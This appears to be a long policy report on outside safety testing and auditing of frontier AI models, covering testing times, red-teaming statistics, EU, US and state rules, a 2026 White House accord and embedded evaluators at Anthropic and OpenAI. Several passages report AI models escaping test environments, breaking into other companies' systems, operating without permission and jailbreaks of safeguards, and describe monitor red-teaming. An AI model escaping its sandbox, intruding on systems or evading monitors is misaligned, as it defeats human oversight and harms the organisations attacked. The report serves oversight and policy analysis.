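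Outside experts had months with GPT-4, but most of those who spoke to Murgia had put in 10 to 40 hours each, at most one full-time week. Even if testers work the same number of hours, a short deadline takes away the chance to think about a strange result, build a new test and come back, and to see whether the developer's fix worked. Charnock and colleagues likewise argue for longer evaluations, in which testers can design their own methods, correct bugs and repeat their runs.

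METR's experience with o3 supports the complaint. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time ...*, METR says it tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with "simple agent scaffolds", which are basic software that lets the model act. It expected higher scores with more effort. Underestimating a model's capabilities is more worrying than overestimating them, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

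OpenAI did not directly answer the charge in public that it had cut testing time from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated safety framework. OpenAI partly answered the charge in the o3 system card, where it wrote that it had run automated evaluations throughout training and on intermediate versions, leaving only a final round for the launch candidates. It also accepted that its own results and its partners' were lower bounds on what the models could do.

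### What the companies say they allow

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and grades companies on safety, has asked developers about their outside testing. In this table, OpenAI's answers for o3 come from the institute's summer 2025 survey, and the rest comes from its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, from later that year.

| Model | Longest access for any outside tester | Deepest access to the model | Names its testers? |
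|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base version | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base version | Yes |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Safety filters off | No |
| xAI Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base version | No |
| Z.ai GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base version | Yes |

The survey's options also included fine-tuning without restrictions and direct access to a model's internals. None of these companies reported giving testers either.

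The companies reported these durations themselves, and each figure is for the tester who had the most time. OpenAI's answer for o3 is consistent with both METR's 15 days and the Financial Times story, since other testers may have had only a few days. The two longest periods come from companies that didn't name their testers, so outsiders can't check the figures with those testers. xAI had told the Institute that summer that it commissioned no such testing for the model covered by the earlier survey.

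Anthropic's testers had less time. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, and Charnock and colleagues put both AISI's evaluation and Apollo's at less than a week.

The terms of publication also varied. OpenAI had the right to approve publications, except those about tests that outsiders ran independently on the released model. Google DeepMind had its own experts review the outsiders' raw data, rate how serious the harms were and write the reports. Z.ai, a Chinese company, said its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was released. Its stated terms for publication were the most generous, but the only tester it named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to a government ministry.

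Comparable figures for 2026 models are scarce. One of the few precise ones is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into the Zero Energy network. UK AISI tested it for four days before release, from November 10 to 13, 2026, which doesn't suggest that testing periods have grown. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

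### What 10 or 40 hours can show

Elementary statistics can show how high a model's failure rate could still be after a test finds no harmful answers. Suppose each attack has probability p of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harmful answers in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with such a result. When n is large, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

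A red-teamer who makes 20 attempts an hour makes 200 in 10 hours. If none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. After 40 hours and 800 failed attempts, the bound falls to about 0.4%.

A failure rate below 0.4% is weak reassurance for a product with millions of users. If they make a million requests of the same kind, a rate of 0.375% would produce 3,750 harmful answers. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million attempts without a failure. At 20 an hour, that would take 75 people a year of full-time work. Automated attacks are much faster, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that they capped the number of requests testers could make.

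If the true rate is at the bound, an attacker who repeats the same 40 hours of work has a 95% chance of success. The chance reaches 50% after about nine hours.

Real attackers don't make random attempts. They learn from each refusal, drop what isn't working and copy methods that other people have posted. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, the failure rate for everyone who knows it may be close to 100%, however low it was before. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. If testers had made 20 attempts an hour and stopped after five hours without a success, they would have calculated an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

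Testers also break the assumption. Twenty rewordings of one idea are closer to one attempt than to 20, so the true n is smaller than the count and the true bound is higher. But experts are much better at this than most customers. If a good red-teamer tries for 40 hours and fails, that is decent evidence that a curious teenager will fail too, but much weaker evidence that a determined group would fail given a year.

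OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in its system card for o3. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from its existing results, and it warned that this can make the range too narrow when a model almost always or almost never succeeds and there are few attempts. In the extreme case, if all 200 answers in a test were safe, every new sample would also contain only safe answers. The method would then put the failure rate at exactly zero, while the simple formula allows up to 1.5%.

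Quadrupling the hours cuts the bound to a quarter, but hours alone can't bring it low enough, which is a practical version of Casper and colleagues' point about finite queries. A tester who can use gradients to search for attacks, or test the filters separately from the model, learns more in each hour.

### Whether release is the right deadline

A developer could object that this puts too much weight on the last few weeks before launch. If it has tested a model throughout training, the final test only has to cover what changed since the previous one. If it keeps testing after release, it can fix the faults it missed. And if its own staff have used the model for weeks, they will have noticed many of the model's faults.

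The first point is a good defense of a short final test by the developer, but a much weaker defense of a short test by outsiders, who usually haven't seen the earlier versions. Late changes can also be important. UK AISI found a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview better at hacking than the one it tested first, and OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute had broken them.

Testing after release is necessary because testers can't anticipate beforehand everything that millions of people will try. For many harms, such as biased answers or help with petty fraud, a company can fix the problem before it does much damage. But it can't undo a disaster or recall a model that people have downloaded.

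Part of the objection concerns use inside the company. Employees mostly use a model to get work done, which is a poor substitute for attacking it, but they start using it before outsiders have finished testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of GPT-5 ended only after broad internal deployment, and the 2026 index reports the same practice for GPT-5.5. The harm from the dangers that METR studies could begin during this internal use. METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 able to sabotage research or copy itself, the best time to act would already have passed.

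Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean ...* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An extra month of outside testing before the unreleased model's launch would have come too late to prevent this.

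The objection is therefore right that release is the wrong deadline for some risks, but it is a better argument for earlier testing than for shorter testing. A model that might act on its own needs outside testing before employees start to rely on it. The danger of misuse by strangers still rises sharply at launch, so testing in the days before launch is still useful. xAI and Z.ai both told the Institute in 2025 that their outside tests had finished before broad internal deployment. If that is accurate, testing before broad internal deployment is at least possible, although OpenAI's schedule for a more capable model may be harder to change.

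METR has suggested leaving a margin as another way to deal with late access. It judged that its conclusions about GPT-5 would probably still hold for a somewhat better model, as long as the improvement was no bigger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. A test of one model can then give some assurance about the next one while it is still in internal use, though the margin runs out sooner if models improve faster.

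## How pledges became rules (2023 to 2026)

METR had 15 days to test o3, but no law entitled it to any testing time. From 2023, governments asked companies for promises about outside testing, and the EU later turned some of those promises into rules backed by fines.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to internal and external security testing before releasing an AI system, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2023). They specifically committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" and said they would draw on "independent domain experts" for all major releases.

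This promise went further than the 2020 report's recommendation, which a company could meet with an in-house red team at any time. But it was easy to keep, because it covered only models more powerful than any then available and set no minimum for the number of experts, their hours or their access. The companies also promised to publish reports on their major new models, including the results of adversarial testing, though they would decide how much it was responsible to reveal.

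That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 legally required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how the models performed "in relevant AI red-team testing". Companies could have their own staff do all of this testing. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the order as a light-touch approach that relied heavily on voluntary commitments.

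President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. His own order of June 2026 includes a voluntary review framework that resembles Biden's requirements only to a limited extent, though PPC Land (2026), a news site, thinks it mirrors them closely. Biden's order made companies report on their tests, while Trump's invites them to let the government examine the model itself. That would tell officials more, but a company can decline. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump signed the order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over fears that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. In September a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework.

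At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the successor to Bletchley, sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" when assessing risks, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders were involved, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep the second promise by saying so.

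The Seoul text was stronger on what should happen after a bad result. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Critics of the GPT-4 exercise had complained that no such limit existed. But each company would write its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them.

### What the EU Code requires

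The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test them. Developers may use their own staff for this. The requirement to bring in outside testers comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside testing.

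That chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, they must have both their own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. They must complete the assessment before putting the model on the EU market. Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 report had proposed requiring outsiders to test models before deployment.

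Under the first of two exceptions, a company does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. This avoids repeating the work for a minor update. But the company makes the comparison itself, and if it underestimates the new model's risk, the outside evaluators who would be most likely to notice will not be involved.

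A company is also excused if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It can show this with a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible while so few organizations can do this work, but it gives companies little reason to offer terms that a good evaluator would accept.

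The Code requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyze the tests, and gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an indicative minimum for most risks and methods. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5, and UK AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer. The 20-day figure is the closest any of these texts comes to setting a minimum testing time, but a company could still argue that a particular test needed less.

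Access must also be "adequate". Depending on the risk and the method, it can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and gradients, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information about the training data and earlier test results. Casper and colleagues had argued for most of this in 2024. Qualifiers such as "adequate" still matter because the company first decides what is appropriate, and the Commission can only disagree later.

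The Code goes furthest in protecting people who test a model after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with minimal safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections cover much of what Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked for in their safe harbor proposal. But they apply only to evaluators the company has accepted, and the 30-day limit does not cover testing before release.

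The public may not learn much from the earlier tests. A signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report includes any outside evaluations the signatory is free to share, or explains why there were none. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. It had to negotiate to examine Anthropic's Mythos, and it confirmed an agreement on June 1, 2026, according to PPC Land. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The fines are for breaking the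 Act, so a company that never signed the Code would not be fined merely for failing to hire outsiders.

### Disclosure in California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An earlier version of its successor, SB 53, also required audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill in 2025.

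SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing those risks, though it can comply by reporting that none were.

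Such a law still goes further than the voluntary promises, because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes that outsiders will test every major model for weapons risks, that claim can be checked, and the company can face a penalty if it doesn't follow through. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to write something vaguer.

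New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require similar disclosures from January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to the California law. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state requires the outside assessment itself.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The federal government returned to voluntary promises on September 29, 2026, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The Accord followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models had escaped their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety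 Accord*).

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). An independent committee of the company's board will receive the findings and make sure the problems are fixed.

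The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is closer to an audit than anything in the 2023 commitments, and it covers training as well as the product. But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose it builds a filter to stop nine out of ten requests for help with a nerve agent. An auditor could confirm that the filter does this without anyone asking whether letting through the tenth is acceptable.

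On December 3 the administration and the six companies agreed on dates:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

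The pledges remain voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The September text had companies "partner with" an auditor or evaluator to assess their controls, but the December statement has them "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Those could be different jobs, since a firm that monitors a model every day helps run the controls that an auditor is supposed to judge.

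The order of the deadlines makes this worse. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards to audit against, and it would be natural to ask the auditor to help write them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this conflict, in which a firm helps design controls and then issues a favorable report on them. Desai also objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigor.

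Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business, but the gaps are real. Nothing in the Accord stops a company from dropping an auditor who reports bad news, narrowing an audit's scope until it finds no problems, or hiring a firm that already earns far more from it as a consultant. Another working auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The worry is reasonable, because a company that only needs an auditor by New Year's Eve has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

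The Accord also has no penalty for missing the dates. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump has considered a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not specify who might sit on it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a start", and its text says that turning the measures into law may make sense. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. For now, the Accord's main strength is that its promise is specific and public, so anyone can ask in January who the six auditors are.

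### The questions left from 2020

The 2020 report's only formal recommendation on auditing was to create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits. Governments have since gone well beyond that in what they require of companies, but they have made much less progress on the research.

| | EU Code | California and New York | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders assess? | Yes, for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | No, but companies disclose whether they did | Yes, but only the company's controls |
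| Before release? | Yes | Disclosure is due at release | Not specified |
| How long? | 20 business days as an indication | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who qualifies? | Experts with secure systems who agree to confidentiality | Not specified | "Independent", undefined |
| Who hears the result? | The AI Office, and the public in summary | The public, in summary | A committee of the company's board |
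| Penalty | Fines under the AI Act | Fines for breaking disclosure rules | None |

The 2020 report did not settle who should pay. The word "hire" in the White House statement settles that for the Accord, apparently without anyone having studied the alternatives. The EU's qualifications for evaluators cover skills, security and discretion, but not who pays them. Charging developers a levy and having someone else choose the auditor would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but none of these texts sets up such a system.

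The report also called for governments and civil society to hold auditors to account. Under the Accord, the auditor answers to a committee of the audited company's board. That is normal in corporate accounting, but there regulators can also inspect the auditors, and investors read their opinions. The EU comes closer to that kind of outside oversight, since the AI Office can see the evaluators' work and test the model itself.

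The hardest of the 2020 questions was how to audit an AI system at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still describes this as an open challenge, with little agreement on the main risks and with evaluations that often fail to measure what their designers want. METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate the difficulty. An auditor hired in December could check whether a company ran its tests as promised, but would have much more trouble telling the board whether those tests measured what they were supposed to.

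## Embedded evaluators and the argument over independence (2026)

Evaluators need to know how a company trained a model and what the company's monitors have caught to tell whether the model is safer or only better at hiding its faults. In 2026 some evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, using the companies' equipment. They see far more than the GPT-4 red-teamers did, so critics now ask whether people who depend on a company's goodwill can judge it fairly.

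### From one model to a whole company

According to *Updates*, METR's dated list of its publications, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is "not an adequate framework" for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released. Some models are never released. By November, METR (2025) was planning to assess whole companies instead of individual models.

The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the company was progressing. METR then assessed what harm the companies' AI agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started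 operating without permission on a small scale. It also concluded that they could not have kept this up against strong countermeasures, but it expected that reassurance to weaken within months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. This was an improvement, but not a permanent one. The following month, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post about Sol.

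METR disclosed that any company could leave the pilot before approving the use of its information, and that METR would not tell the public if one did. This was a serious weakness, because readers can't know whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and left. The four companies that stayed may have been the ones with the least to hide.

METR also acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main conclusions. A commenter on METR's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company did. That seems right, and evaluators don't usually provide so much of the evidence against themselves.

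Evaluators who looked at whole companies also brought back red-teaming in its older sense, attacking an organization's defenses. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise. In October METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

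### Six people at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not other companies did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal and then attacks it.

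Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving such access to METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do. METR can publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions, only within categories of sensitive information defined in advance.

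However, Anthropic decides which information belongs in those categories. It could interpret a narrow category broadly, and METR's only remedy would be to tell the public.

Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power. Outsiders would therefore see the private information and publish evidence and conclusions. The 2020 report had made almost the same case for auditing.

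Anthropic also published criteria for choosing evaluators, who need expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. To count as independent, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July. The other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

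Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that access alone doesn't make an evaluation credible. Reviewers also need the right expertise, and their results are hard to compare if they use different methods. Solaiman also warned that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator inside the company has an advantage here because it can study agents in the form that employees use.

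Giving more people access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Its openness about the incident is reassuring, but a company that wanted to limit METR's access could cite it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

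On September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later the company published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is normal in computer security and sensible for a jailbreak, which other people could copy. It is harder to justify when an assessor finds that OpenAI has described its safeguards inaccurately, because publishing that gives attackers little they can use.

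OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes models' internal workings. All four assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI has also drawn up protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

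According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six-person team will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning a model working against its own alignment or the controls on it. The team will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

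METR will study misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed to another test of the company's monitoring.

Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and those researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but it is closer to the in-house expertise that the 2020 report praised than to auditing.

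The fullest public account of the terms comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This table sets it beside what METR and Apollo have agreed:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
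| Who decides what can appear | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator disclose that redactions affected its work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment | None for its November assessment, but free use of models | Not stated | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

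The ban on publishing results about internal-only models undermines much of the point of embedding Transluce. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived people, it could not tell the public. It would tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is to receive the full, unredacted findings. At least the board will see these findings. Nathan Labenz doubted that the findings on GPT-4 had reached it. Transluce can also appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions.

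OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the program's assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

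Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Requiring confirmation is reasonable, since staff can be wrong about work outside their own team. The rule on who may talk is worse, because an employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem can't raise it with Apollo in confidence.

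Lama Ahmad, who ran the GPT-4 expert program and now leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, replied that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

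Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but finds that it does not keep Altman's promise. Both judgments are fair. The program plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, whose terms are less demanding than that promise. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, so the pilot may be a step toward what Altman described.

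### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports for a year before the embedded arrangement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR found the redactions justified on balance.

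The following May, METR (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but that later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, which let readers see what had changed.

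On October 20, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. It released two more publications on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold, which was meant to show when AI was greatly speeding up AI development.

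According to the public version of the August report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

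The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible word by word, but it gave readers more confidence than the company itself had, a mismatch that attacking the finished model could not have revealed.

The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigated the speed-up itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. Between August 12 and October 29, METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic, starting two months before the company announced the embedded arrangement. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

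METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure was only 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

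### Why evaluators need to disclose redactions

METR warned at the start of its November assessment that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets.

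Under its agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without this right, a redacted report can badly mislead readers. Suppose an evaluator finds ten pieces of evidence, eight pointing to danger and two reassuring, and the company removes six of the eight because they contain trade secrets. Readers then see two pieces on each side and think the evidence is evenly balanced. If the evaluator can tell them that the company removed six pieces central to the evaluator's conclusion, they know that the remaining four are not a fair sample.

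The disclosure also discourages redaction, because a company that could delete evidence unnoticed would have little reason to hold back. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each deletion, but news coverage still led with how much was missing.

If OpenAI declines to confirm something that an employee told Apollo Research, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency".

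Readers who know that evidence is missing still don't know what it was. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment on questions where competent people might disagree with it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a higher standard in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wrote that outside scientists have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their answers to difficult scientific questions. Cotra thought METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face came fairly close to this standard because it explained its methods, though it did not publish its prompts or code. The November assessment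 of Anthropic fell well short because Anthropic would not allow METR to meet the standard.

### Is METR independent?

SE Gyges, who writes the Very Sane AI Newsletter, had already argued on September 16 that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and had no authority "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". This was a month before Anthropic published its terms and seven weeks before METR's November reports. Gyges's argument is still the most thorough case against METR as a check on the company, and METR's disclosures support much of it.

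People use "independence" to mean several things. An evaluator may take no money from a company but still be on friendly terms with it, or may be free to publish even though the company can make it leave. METR is much more independent in some of these ways than in others.

Anthropic chose METR, and Amodei named it in his original pledge. OpenAI chose all four of its assessors. No regulator, court or public body took part in either choice. Few organizations have the expertise, so an impartial selector might well have picked METR too, but that selector could also have replaced METR if its work became too lenient.

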